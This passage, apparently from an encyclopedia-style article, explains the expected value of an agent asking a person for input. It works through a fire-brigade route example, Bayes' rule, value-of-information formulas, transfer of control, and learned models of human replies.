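# The expected value of asking a person for input during a sequential decision

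## The agent, its decision and the person it can ask

The expected value of asking a person for input is a quantity from decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. It measures how much better an agent can expect to do by asking someone a question before acting than by acting on the information it already has. The agent is usually a computer program, such as a scheduling assistant or a route planner. Its decision is sequential when one choice leads to another. Asking is one of the actions the agent can take, and a question asked now can save or waste time later.

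To calculate the expected value of asking, the agent needs a way to score outcomes and a way to represent what it does not know. A small example can introduce both.

### Two routes to a fire

In *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, Jung (2010) describes a software assistant that has to find its fire brigade a quick route to one of the fires burning in a city after an earthquake. Route 1 is direct but crosses a bridge that may have collapsed, which would force the brigade to take a long detour. Route 2 is less direct and crosses no bridge. The assistant can ask whether the bridge is passable, and the two possible replies are that its condition is good or that it is bad. Jung credits the passage to Michael Fleming's 2003 doctoral thesis.

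Jung attaches no travel times or probabilities to the story, so the figures below are invented for illustration. The agent gives the bridge a 0.6 chance of standing, and it can call someone who may know whether it is.

| | Bridge stands (0.6) | Bridge has collapsed (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Route 2 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

Fewer minutes are better, and for the moment nothing else matters.

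Decision theorists score each outcome with a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes that the decision-maker prefers. Here the utility of a journey is its length in minutes with a minus sign in front, so that −10 beats −25 and −25 beats −40. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

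The expected utility of Route 1 is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−40) = −22, an average journey of 22 minutes. For Route 2 it is −25. An agent that maximises expected utility and has nobody to ask therefore takes Route 1. Compared with the safe road, the brigade gains 15 minutes if the bridge stands and loses 15 if it does not, and the agent accepts this risk because the bridge has a 60% chance of standing.

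### Belief, and how evidence changes it

The agent's belief, written b, is the 0.6 probability that the bridge is standing. In general, a belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possibility the agent cannot rule out. With only two possibilities, one number is enough because the probabilities sum to 1. The bridge is either up or down, and b describes the agent's information about it. A second agent with a camera on the riverbank would hold a different belief about the same bridge.

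The average time by Route 1 is 10b + 40(1 − b) = 40 − 30b minutes, which equals the 25 minutes of Route 2 when b is 0.5. The agent should take the bridge if b is above 0.5 and the long way round if it is below. Its current value of 0.6 is close to that threshold.

Evidence moves the belief, and Bayes' rule fixes by how much. For each possibility, the agent multiplies its old probability by the probability of seeing that evidence if the possibility were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

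updated b(s) = P(evidence | s) × b(s) ÷ Σ P(evidence | s′) × b(s′)

The letter s stands for one possibility, and the sum in the denominator covers all of them. Suppose a loud crash comes from the direction of the river. The agent estimates that it would hear such a crash with probability 0.9 if the bridge had fallen, and 0.3 if the bridge were intact, because other structures are also collapsing. The two products are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for a standing bridge and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a collapsed one. Dividing 0.18 by the sum of the two products, 0.54, gives a new probability of one third that the bridge is standing. The average time by Route 1 rises to 30 minutes, and the agent switches to Route 2.

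A reply from a person enters the belief by the same rule. The agent needs to have some idea of how likely each reply is if the bridge stands, and how likely if it has fallen. Without those probabilities it cannot say what a reply of "good" is evidence for. (The crash was only for illustration. In the example proper nothing has been heard from the river, and b is 0.6.)

### Decisions that come in a series

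A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might face. "Take Route 1 if b is above 0.5, otherwise Route 2" is a complete policy for the brigade as long as it chooses only once. But on a real journey, the brigade may set out for the bridge, find rubble in the road, and have to choose again with less time left.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

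- states, which for the brigade combine its position with the condition of the bridge;
- actions, such as driving on or turning back;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state;
- rewards, here −1 for every minute that passes.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe use MDPs to determine when a program should hand a decision to a person. They call the model a natural choice because it represents costs, benefits and uncertainty explicitly and allows lookahead over whole sequences of actions.

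An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. The brigade's agent cannot, because the bridge is out of sight of the fire station. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops this assumption. The agent receives observations that depend on the hidden state, updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each one, and follows a policy that assigns an action to each belief. In this model, asking is an ordinary action that leaves the brigade where it is, takes some time and produces an observation. Planning over beliefs makes the problem much larger, because the policy has to cover every value of b between 0 and 1 instead of just the bridge's two conditions.

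### A fact, a preference or the decision itself

When the agent asks about the bridge, it is asking for a fact. A person can also state a preference or make the decision for the agent. These three kinds of input enter the calculation at different places.

Learning a fact changes the agent's belief about the world but not its utilities. If the agent learns that the bridge is down, a 25-minute trip by Route 2 is exactly as good or bad as before.

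Learning a preference, by contrast, can change the agent's best choice without changing its beliefs about the bridge. So far the agent has treated every minute as equally bad, but the brigade's commander may not. Suppose she cares only about arriving within half an hour, and is indifferent between 10 minutes and 25. Route 2 then becomes the better choice, because it is certain to succeed, while Route 1 succeeds with probability 0.6. If the agent is unsure which aim the commander has, it can hold a belief about that too, and update it by the same rule when she replies.

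The third kind of input is the decision itself. The agent asks the commander which route to take, she says "Route 2", and the brigade takes it. Researchers who study adjustable autonomy, meaning systems that vary how much they decide for themselves, call this a transfer of control. The agent no longer has to work out the best route, but it needs some estimate of how well the commander chooses, or it has no grounds for preferring her choice to its own.

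Jung makes the same division using terms from an earlier Waterloo thesis by M. Cheng, which distinguishes a partial transfer of control, where the agent asks for information and then decides, from a full transfer, where the person decides. An example about rescheduling a meeting shows how one person's preference can determine whether another person should make the decision. Ed, who was due to present, has cancelled, so the agent first asks Bob, the group leader, what to prioritise. If Bob wants the meeting to be early, the agent picks the slot. If he wants it to suit the presenter, the agent lets Ed choose, because Ed is the better judge of that.

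The boundary between the kinds is not always sharp. When the commander says "Route 2", the agent could obey. It could also treat her words as evidence that she has heard something about the bridge, update its belief, and choose for itself. If it thought she was poorly informed, it might even stay with Route 1. Before any calculation starts, a designer has to decide whether the commander or the agent makes the final choice.

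### From statistical experiments to questions for a user

The calculation predates the programs that now use it. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) was written for people who must decide under uncertainty but can first pay for an experiment, such as a sample from a production process. It lists the data that any such problem requires, and each item on the list also applies to the fire brigade.

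| Raiffa and Schlaifer's term | In the route example |
|---|---|
| Terminal acts | Take Route 1, take Route 2 |
| States of nature | Bridge stands, bridge has collapsed |
| Experiments | Ask the person, or do not ask |
| Outcomes of an experiment | The replies "good" and "bad" |
| Utilities | Minutes, with a minus sign |
| Probabilities | The belief, and the chance of each reply |

They then distinguish terminal analysis from preposterior analysis. Terminal analysis means choosing an act once the result of the experiment is known. Preposterior analysis means choosing the experiment before anyone has run it, as an agent does when it considers whether to ask a person. For each possible result, the analyst finds the act that would then be best, and then averages the resulting utilities over the results.

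Raiffa and Schlaifer also lay out the same problem in what they call the normal form, where the analyst compares complete strategies. Each strategy names an experiment and assigns an act to every result. The brigade has six. Two are to drive off at once by one road or the other. The other four begin with the question and differ in which route follows which reply. One of these is absurd, because the brigade would cross the bridge only if told that it is bad. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that both methods lead to the same course of action. They prefer to take the results one at a time. The choice of method hardly matters with six strategies, but with ten possible replies and ten routes, the normal form would include ten billion strategies that begin with the question.

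The book also defines the value of knowing the true state for certain and the value of a sample. Subtracting the cost of the sample from its value gives the "net gain of sampling". This requires measuring both on the same scale. Money is the obvious one, though Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that patients cured or hours of research can also work. The brigade can use minutes to some extent, since time spent waiting for a reply is lost at the fire, but the annoyance of the person who picks up the phone is harder to convert into minutes.

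Raiffa and Schlaifer say that any analysis begins with an intuitive selection of the options worth considering, and they call the search for the best of all possible courses of action "hopeless". The same limit applies to an agent with a question to ask. The calculation ranks only the routes and questions on the agent's list, so it cannot find a third route or a better question that nobody listed.

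Ronald Howard, an American decision analyst, gave the subject its usual name in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". He showed how to calculate the value of information in a decision problem, and used a bidding example to show that information on two independent quantities together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. An agent that values its possible questions separately can therefore undervalue a pair of them. In 1974, Ponssard's *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form* described the value of information as one of the cornerstones of decision analysis.

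Work on software that acts on a user's behalf extended the idea from running experiments to asking people. In 1998, Fleming and Cohen's *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* proposed that such programs should be able to ask the user for further input under certain conditions, using email as an example. A year later, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft drew on a scheduling program called LookOut to argue for combining automated services with direct control by the user. Systems in daily use followed, including the Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that managed meetings for a research group in California.

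Scerri and colleagues list four tests from the late 1990s for when these programs should involve the user. A program could hand over the decision when doing so had the higher expected utility, when its own uncertainty was high, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when it was unable to make the decision.

The route example shows why the first of these tests, expected utility, is the most defensible. Suppose Route 2 took 9 minutes instead of 25. The agent would be just as uncertain about the bridge, so a test based on uncertainty alone would still have it ask, even though Route 2 would now be faster whatever the reply. A test based on harm considers how bad a mistake could be but ignores how likely it is, so the agent would ask the commander even if it were 99 per cent sure that the bridge was standing. The fourth test would never apply, since the agent can always pick a road. Expected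 utility accounts for both the stakes and the odds, but it requires numbers for both, which the cruder tests mostly don't need.

Calculating the expected value of asking also requires numbers about the person. Unlike a production line that a statistician samples, a person may be unwilling to answer. In later work that weighs the benefit of asking against its cost, Fleming and Cohen's framework depends on a model of whether the user has the knowledge the program needs, is willing to provide it, and would understand the request.

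## Summing over the possible replies

Raiffa and Schlaifer's method of valuing an experiment before anyone runs it also applies to a phone call about the bridge, and can be written as a single formula over the possible replies.

### Building the formula

Take one reply, r, by itself. After hearing it, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and scores every action afresh. Let E[U(a) | r] be the expected utility of action a once the agent has heard r. The agent takes the action with the highest score, so after this reply it can expect

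max_a E[U(a) | r]

where max_a means the largest value over all the actions open to it.

Before the call, the agent does not know which r it will get. It therefore multiplies the figure for each reply by P(r), the probability of hearing that reply, and adds up the results. The probabilities come from the agent's reply model, which gives the chance of each possible reply to a question in light of what the agent believes. Finally, the agent subtracts what it could expect without asking, which is the expected utility of its best action under its present belief:

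value of asking = Σ_r P(r) max_a E[U(a) | r] − max_a E[U(a)]

The two halves differ only in when the agent chooses. In the sum, it chooses after hearing the reply, so it can pick a different action for each one, whereas in the subtracted term it must choose one action for all cases.

Suppose the person on the phone knows the state of the bridge and reports it correctly. The agent then assigns probability 0.6 to hearing "good", because that is its probability that the bridge is standing. Each cell below is a journey time multiplied by the probability of the reply.

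| | Reply "good" (0.6) | Reply "bad" (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | 22 minutes |
| Route 2 | 0.6 × 25 = 15 | 0.4 × 25 = 10 | 25 minutes |
| Better route for each reply | 6 | 10 | 16 minutes |

Acting now costs 22 minutes on average and acting after the reply costs 16, so asking is worth 6 minutes.

All six minutes of the expected saving come from the reply "bad". After "good", the brigade takes Route 1, as it would have done without the call. After "bad", it switches to Route 2 and saves 15 minutes, which contributes 0.4 × 15 = 6 minutes on average. Hearing "bad" raises the expected journey from 22 minutes to 25, but without the call the brigade would have spent 40 minutes on the road.

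Raiffa and Schlaifer assigned a value to knowing the true state for certain and to seeing only a sample. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, calls these the expected value of perfect information and the expected value of sample information, and defines a third quantity between them, the value of learning one unknown exactly while others remain. An accurate reply about the bridge counts as perfect information here because nothing else in the example is uncertain. With these two routes and this belief, therefore, no question to anyone can save the brigade more than six minutes on average.

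The most a reply can be worth depends on the belief b. An accurate reply is worth 15(1 − b) minutes when b is above 0.5 and 15b minutes when it is below. This value peaks at 7.5 minutes when b is 0.5, then falls to 1.5 minutes at 0.9 and nine seconds at 0.99.

An agent may not trust its estimate of 0.6. Iskandar's paper is about decision-makers whose evidence supports a set of probabilities, and one of his proposals is to compute the value of information for each probability and report the range. If the agent can say only that b is between 0.4 and 0.8, the value of an accurate reply ranges from 3 minutes, at b = 0.8, to 7.5 minutes, at b = 0.5. A call that takes two minutes is worth making anywhere in that range, but whether to make one that takes five depends on which probability is right.

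The agent can use the same sum when it is unsure of a person's preferences, provided it can put them on a common scale. Suppose it thinks the commander is equally likely to care about every minute or only about arriving within half an hour, and that in the second case a late arrival is as bad to her as 30 lost minutes. In the first case, the expected losses are 22 minutes for Route 1 and 25 for Route 2, as before. In the second, they are 0.4 × 30 = 12 for Route 1 and zero for Route 2. Without asking, the agent should take Route 2, which has an average loss of 12.5, against 17 for Route 1. If it asks her first, it can choose the better route in each case, and the average loss is 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 0 = 11, so the question is worth 1.5 minutes.

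### Fleming and Cohen's rule

Fleming and Cohen turned this sum into a rule for programs that can interrupt their users. As Jung presents it, the system estimates how much its performance would improve if it asked, estimates what the interaction would cost, and asks only if the improvement is larger. The improvement is

benefits = EU(ask) − EU(no question)

and EU(no question) is the expected utility of the most promising action given what the system already knows, which for the brigade is −22. The asking term has two layers:

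EU(ask) = P(response) × EU(response) + (1 − P(response)) × EU(no question)

EU(response) = Σ_j P(r_j) × EU(a_j | r_j)

If the user stays silent or does not know the answer, the system takes the action it would have taken anyway, so EU(no question) appears again in the upper line. The lower line is the sum over replies. It also includes a maximum that the notation does not show, because a_j is the action that the system would choose after reply r_j. If the person is certain to answer, EU(ask) is −16 and the benefit is 6 minutes. If making the call is as bad as losing four minutes, the agent should make it, for a net benefit of two minutes. If it is as bad as losing eight, the brigade should drive without calling.

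Fleming and Cohen designed the rule for what they call single decisions, in which the system decides whether to interact, chooses one action and carries it out. They illustrated their framework with examples from sports scheduling and also discussed a qualitative version for applications with sparse data (Fleming and Cohen, 2001).

*Decision Methods for Adaptive Task-Sharing in Associate Systems* (Paterson and Fehling, 2013), written in the early 1990s and posted online much later, applies the same reasoning to robots on Mars. When a rover reaches the edge of a field of rocks, the system that manages it from orbit has to decide how wide a detour to plan. The system can interpret the rover's picture of the field by itself or send the picture to the mission's staff on Earth. Sending it takes 10 to 45 minutes for the signal's round trip, plus however long the staff take to study the picture.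 The utility is the total time to the next site, so the benefit of consulting the staff and the delay it causes are already in the same unit. When Paterson and Fehling solved the model with different numerical assessments, the best policy was sometimes to consult and sometimes to act alone, depending on the system's prior beliefs about the terrain and on how well it and the staff could read pictures.

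Papers define "value of information" differently. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the whole expected reward of acting after the answer, without subtracting the value of acting immediately. The assistant in that paper then checks whether this reward, less the costs, exceeds the value of acting immediately. For the brigade, this means comparing −16 with −22, which leads to the same decision.

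### Why a free reply cannot hurt on average

If asking carries no penalty, and the agent interprets the reply correctly and may ignore it, then the agent cannot expect to do worse by asking, because it can still take a₀, the action it would take now.

1. After any reply r, the agent can still take a₀, so its best action is at least as good: max_a E[U(a) | r] ≥ E[U(a₀) | r].
2. This holds for every reply, so it also holds for the weighted totals: Σ_r P(r) max_a E[U(a) | r] ≥ Σ_r P(r) E[U(a₀) | r].
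3. The right-hand side equals E[U(a₀)], which is max_a E[U(a)], because a₀ is the best action now.

Subtracting max_a E[U(a)] from both sides leaves a value of asking that is zero or more.

The third step uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the updated beliefs average out to the present belief when each is weighted by the probability of its reply. For each possibility s, the probability of a reply r times the updated belief in s equals P(r | s) × b(s). The P(r | s) terms add up to 1 over all the replies, so the total is b(s). In the example, the belief goes to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6, the same as the present belief. An agent that expected the reply to raise its belief on average should have raised it already. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) includes a line-by-line proof that uses the same property.

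Poh and Horvitz, in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013), explain this result using a grid of numbers. Picking the best entry in each column never gives a worse total than committing to one row. In the table above, committing to Route 1 gives 6 + 16 = 22, while picking by column gives 6 + 10 = 16.

There is also a geometric argument, which *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) states in half a sentence. On a graph of expected utility against b, Route 2 is a flat line at −25, and Route 1 is a straight line that climbs from −40 to −10. The agent always takes the higher line, so its best expected utility is flat up to b = 0.5 and then rises. A curve that follows the highest of several straight lines is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on it never passes below it. An accurate reply moves b to 0 or 1, where the agent's best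 expected utility is −25 or −10. At b = 0.6, the line joining those two points is at −16 and the curve is at −22, so the value of asking is the gap of 6 between them.

The proof works for a series of decisions if U(a) stands for the total reward of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves this version the same way, by fixing an arbitrary action and averaging over what the agent might learn. The paper describes the result as a simple case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision problem.

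The guarantee applies to an average that the agent calculates beforehand with its own probabilities, so a particular reply can still send the brigade down the wrong road.

### What the proof takes for granted

The result is usually named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), his theorem requires that the agent's choice not affect which state the world is in, that the agent later follow the plan it makes now, and that its beliefs obey the ordinary rules of probability. An agent that asks about the bridge must also meet some more practical conditions.

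The same actions must remain available after the reply. Suppose the police close the road to the bridge while the agent is on the phone. The brigade then has to take Route 2 whatever the person says, and the call has raised the expected time from 22 minutes to 25. Software can lose an option less visibly. In the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, a language model proposes several candidate actions and the assistant picks the best. After an answer it draws new candidates, which may not include the action it would otherwise have taken. They therefore claim the guarantee only for an assistant that considers enough samples when it acts.

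The question must also change nothing except the agent's information. The agent can subtract delay and annoyance from the value of asking, but some side effects change the decision itself. A bidder who asks the auctioneer in front of the whole room whether a painting is genuine may learn that it is and still end up worse off, because rival bidders hear the answer too. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* cites 1984 work by Brian Skyrms on games of this general kind, where the players' actions change the probabilities of the states and more information can lower expected utility.

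Finally, the agent must have a correct model of how the reply relates to what it already knows. Suppose it started with a belief of 0.75 that the bridge was standing, which is odds of 3 to 1. It then heard a radio bulletin about damage along the river, which it judged twice as likely if the bridge had fallen, so the odds dropped to 1.5 to 1, or a belief of 0.6. When it calls the commander, she has heard the same bulletin and nothing else, and she says "bad" because of it. An agent with a correct model would give her reply no weight, because she would have said the same thing whether or not the bridge was standing. But if the agent treats her as an independent witness and halves the odds again, its belief falls to 0.43. It then takes Route 2, which averages 25 minutes, instead of Route 1, which would have averaged 22. Asking therefore makes the brigade's journey three minutes longer on average,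 even though the call was free and the commander reported what she had heard.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study this mistake with the roles reversed. In their model, a person receives a recommendation from an AI system and treats it as independent of her own evidence, although the two overlap. The paper splits the benefit of the recommendation into its value to someone who uses it perfectly and a penalty for using it badly. When the penalty exceeds that value, an informative recommendation makes her decisions worse. The formula gives an upper limit on what any imperfect user of the same information can gain.

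### Uncertainty removed and minutes saved

The proof also shows that the two sides are equal when a₀ remains a best action after every possible reply. The agent then does just as well by carrying on as planned, whatever the person says, so the question saves no time.

Suppose the agent asks whether the river is running high. It considers "yes" and "no" equally likely, and its belief that the bridge is standing would fall to 0.52 after "yes" and rise to 0.68 after "no". Both figures are above the threshold of 0.5, so the brigade takes Route 1 either way. The expected journey times are 24.4 and 19.6 minutes, which average to the same 22 minutes as before, so the agent would learn more about the bridge without shortening the expected journey.

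Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty, whatever its effect on the decision. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and whether a bridge is standing, if the probability is 0.6, has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If eight crew members are equally likely to be driving tonight, and all drive at the same speed, the driver's identity has an entropy of three bits.

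| Question | Information gain | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bridge standing? | 0.97 bits | 6 minutes |
| Is the river high? | 0.02 bits | 0 minutes |
| Who is driving? | 3 bits | 0 minutes |
| Is the bridge standing, when Route 2 takes only 9 minutes? | 0.97 bits | 0 minutes |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to the use of information gain in their own field because it takes no account of how well the assistant will do at the task. It can therefore give a high score to questions that have no bearing on the user's request, such as who is driving, and an agent that maximises information gain will ask them.

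Information gain also does not account for the stakes. If the detour after a collapsed bridge takes longer than 40 minutes, the uncertainty about the bridge is still 0.97 bits, but the value of asking rises by 0.4 minutes for each extra minute of detour, because a brigade without a reply would still risk the bridge. The value stops rising at 9 minutes, when the detour reaches 47.5 minutes. Beyond that point, a brigade without a reply would take Route 2, so the call can save time only by revealing that the bridge is safe. This saves an expected 0.6 × 15 = 9 minutes, however long the detour is.

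The two measures agree for one kind of decision, in which the agent states a probability for the bridge and loses points according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Amin and colleagues show that the value of a signal then equals its information gain. If the agent instead estimates a quantity and the penalty is the square of the error, the value is the reduction in variance. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) states the general result using convex curves like the one on the graph of the two routes. Every decision problem has such a curve, and every such curve belongs to some decision problem. An agent that chooses questions by entropy is therefore choosing them as if its goal were a good logarithmic score, which is not the goal of the brigade's agent.

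Information gain still has the practical advantage of requiring no utilities. A designer can compute it without specifying what the agent will do with an answer or how bad a mistake would be. In a series of decisions, an answer "changes no action" only if it changes no later action either, and the driver's name might affect what the agent does tomorrow.

### When the person makes the choice

So far, the agent has heard the reply and then chosen. In a transfer of control, the commander says "Route 1" or "Route 2" and the brigade goes. The agent no longer picks the best action for each reply, so the maximum inside the sum disappears:

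EU(transfer) = Σ_d P(d) E[U(d) | the person chooses d]

Here d is the decision the person makes. The proof no longer applies, because its first step requires that the agent can take a₀ whatever the reply. A transfer can have a negative value even when it carries no penalty.

Suppose the commander picks Route 1 with probability 0.6, whatever the state of the bridge. Route 1 then averages 22 minutes when she chooses it and Route 2 takes 25, so the expected journey time is 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 25 = 23.2 minutes. That is 1.2 minutes longer than if the agent had not called her.

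A commander who can see the bridge, and always chooses correctly, also picks Route 1 with probability 0.6, because the bridge is standing 60% of the time. Her journeys average 16 minutes. A third commander, who has been misinformed, always picks Route 1 if the bridge has collapsed, but only a third of the time if it is standing. Her overall probability of picking Route 1 is also 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.6.

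| Commander | Picks Route 1 if the bridge stands | Picks Route 1 if it has collapsed | Journey if she decides | Journey if the agent decides after hearing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can see the bridge | always | never | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Ignores the bridge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 23.2 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Misinformed | ⅓ | always | 28 minutes | 19 minutes |

The probabilities of the choices are the same in every row, but the journey times differ by up to 12 minutes. To value handing over the decision, the agent has to know how the person's choice depends on whether the bridge is standing. If she picks Route 1 with probability p when the bridge stands and q when it has collapsed, the expected journey time is 25 − 9p + 6q minutes. Handing over the decision is better than acting now if 3p − 2q is greater than 1. For example, a commander who never picks Route 1 when the bridge has collapsed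 meets this condition if she picks it more than a third of the time when the bridge stands.

In the right-hand column, the agent treats the commander's choice as information and is free to overrule it. An agent that knows the misinformed commander's habits benefits from asking her. When she says "Route 2", the bridge is certainly standing, and the brigade can cross it in 10 minutes. When she says "Route 1", the chance that it is standing is only a third, so the brigade takes the long way round. The expected time is 19 minutes, three less than without her. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also treats human decisions as signals, and measures how much they add for a rational decision-maker who already has other information, such as an AI system's predictions. By that measure, a commander whose choices depend only on what the agent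 already knows adds nothing, even if her choices are sensible.

If the agent has a correct model of the person, keeping the final choice can never do worse than transferring it, because the agent could always copy her decision. But keeping the choice requires p, q and a list of everything her choice might depend on, whereas a transfer requires only an estimate of how well her decisions turn out. Scerri and colleagues call this the expected quality of a decision, which they describe as the probability of each decision times its utility. They say it should reflect how likely the person is to decide appropriately.

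The utility of Route 1 has to be its utility on the occasions when the commander picks it, which is −10 for the commander who can see the bridge and −30 for the misinformed one. If the agent instead multiplies the commander's 0.6 by the ordinary 22 minutes of Route 1, it gets 23.2 minutes for all three commanders, including the one who can see the bridge. To get the right figures from past journeys, the agent needs a record of how long they took, not only which routes the commander chose, and the bridges must have been as likely to be standing then as this one is now.

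## Predicting what the person will say

The sum over replies needs a probability P(r) for each reply r. In the bridge example, these probabilities came directly from the agent's belief, because the person on the phone knew the state of the bridge and reported it correctly. But many people know less, and many questions are not about the bridge itself, so the agent has to get P(r) another way. It can work out how replies depend on the facts, learn from records of earlier replies, or assume that people tend to recommend good options.

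### Averaging over the belief

Let θ stand for whatever the agent does not know and the reply depends on, such as the condition of the bridge or the aim of the commander. For each possible θ, the agent needs P(r | θ), the probability of hearing r if θ is the truth. It then averages over its belief:

P(r) = Σ_θ b(θ) P(r | θ)

For an accurate informant who says "good", the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, as before. For the question about the river, if the river is high with probability 0.433 when the bridge stands and 0.6 when it has collapsed, the agent expects "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.433 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.5. This total, P(r), is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so an agent that updates its belief correctly already computes it.

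The formula works for preferences too. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a system that asks a user whether she would rather have a given outcome for sure or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, she should choose the sure outcome when its utility is at least l. Boutilier allows for mistaken answers by giving each type of question fixed rates of false positives and false negatives.

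The brigade's agent could ask the commander whether she prefers a certain 25-minute journey to a gamble with a 75% chance of 10 minutes and a 25% chance of 40. The gamble has a utility of 0.75 on this scale. If she counts every minute, 25 minutes has a utility of 0.5 and she should say no. If she cares only about arriving within half an hour, its utility is 1 and she should say yes. Suppose the agent considers the two aims equally likely and assumes her answers have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. It then expects "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

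The weak point is P(r | θ), which the designer has to supply. The variable θ must also include everything that affects the reply. If the commander's answer depends on whether she has spoken to a crew near the river, θ must include that as well as the state of the bridge.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation when θ can take a continuous range of values. Boutilier considers using a bell curve to represent the belief about a utility. A noisy "yes" cuts the curve in two at l and gives the pieces different weights, so the number of pieces doubles with every question and reaches 1,024 after ten, unless the system approximates them with something simpler. In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues represent each user of a recommender system by a list of numbers that describes her tastes. They note that exact updating is intractable even if the belief is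 a multidimensional bell curve.

### Learning from records of past replies

For this reason, Martin and colleagues propose to do without θ. They train neural networks on logged sessions to predict a user's next reply from the earlier questions and replies, and to predict how much she will like the final recommendation. The designer doesn't have to specify how tastes produce replies, but does need a log from a system that has already questioned many people.

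Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, used learned models to decide whether to ask at all. Their machine sees the features x of a case, such as measurements from a photograph of a galaxy, and has to predict its true label y. Before it commits itself to a prediction ŷ, it can pay a cost c to see the label r that a person gives. In the version that most resembles the sum over replies, they trained three models separately:

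- p_α(y | x) predicts the true label from the features;
- p_β(r | x) predicts the person's reply from the features, and is therefore the reply model;
- p_γ(y | r, x) predicts the true label from the features and the reply together.

With u(ŷ, y) as the utility of predicting ŷ when the truth is y, the expected utilities without and with a query are

u_nq = max_ŷ Σ_y p_α(y | x) u(ŷ, y)

u_q = Σ_r p_β(r | x) max_ŷ Σ_y p_γ(y | r, x) u(ŷ, y) − c

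The machine asks when u_q is greater than u_nq.

Both formulas treat the networks' outputs as real probabilities, so the networks must be calibrated. A model is calibrated if events it assigns a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so Wilder and colleagues corrected each network's output with a curve fitted by Platt's method, a standard technique.

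A poorly calibrated model can be good enough for choosing an action but not for deciding whether to ask. Suppose the agent should assign a probability of 0.6 to the bridge standing but assigns 0.9. It takes Route 1 either way, but with the wrong estimate it values an accurate reply at 1.5 minutes instead of 6, so it doesn't make a call that takes four minutes.

The study mainly compared separate training with joint training. In joint training, all three networks learn together to minimise the team's total loss, which is its classification errors plus a penalty for the questions it asks. The training method needs a loss that changes smoothly, so the study replaced each maximum in the formulas with a weighted average that favours the better options. A network trained this way doesn't have to be right about cases that the machine will pass to a person anyway.

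Wilder and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. The first was to classify galaxies in images from Galaxy Zoo, a volunteer project, with 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. The reply was one volunteer's label, and the truth was the consensus of more than 30. The second was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 microscope slides from the CAMELYON16 competition. The replies came from pathologists working under time pressure, and the truth came from an expert with unlimited time.

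| Task and size of network | Average reduction in loss from joint training | Range over question costs from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, one layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies, two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxies, two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| Slides, one layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Slides, two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
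| Slides, two layers, 50 units | 0.0% | 0.0% to 2.3% |

Joint training helped most when the networks were small and had to leave some cases to people. When the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, the average gain for the largest network on the slides rose from almost nothing to 1.7%. A group containing only 10% of the slides accounted for 68% of the pathologists' errors. The separately trained system got 29% of that group wrong. The jointly trained one got none wrong, but it made more errors on slides where the pathologists were almost always right. However, the group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, and not all the differences between the two methods on this task were statistically significant. The percentages come from small networks built in 2020 and are a poor guide to current models.

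The three-model design is still a clear way to build a reply model, given the right data. Wilder and colleagues had a human reply for every case they used to train it. A deployed agent has replies only for the cases in which it chose to ask, which may differ from the rest. Its records may also come from other people or other cities. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that models trained to imitate people need lengthy data collection and may not transfer to a new environment. A designer without records can have a language model simulate the replies, but these need the same checks as any other prediction.

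### Assuming that people usually recommend the better option

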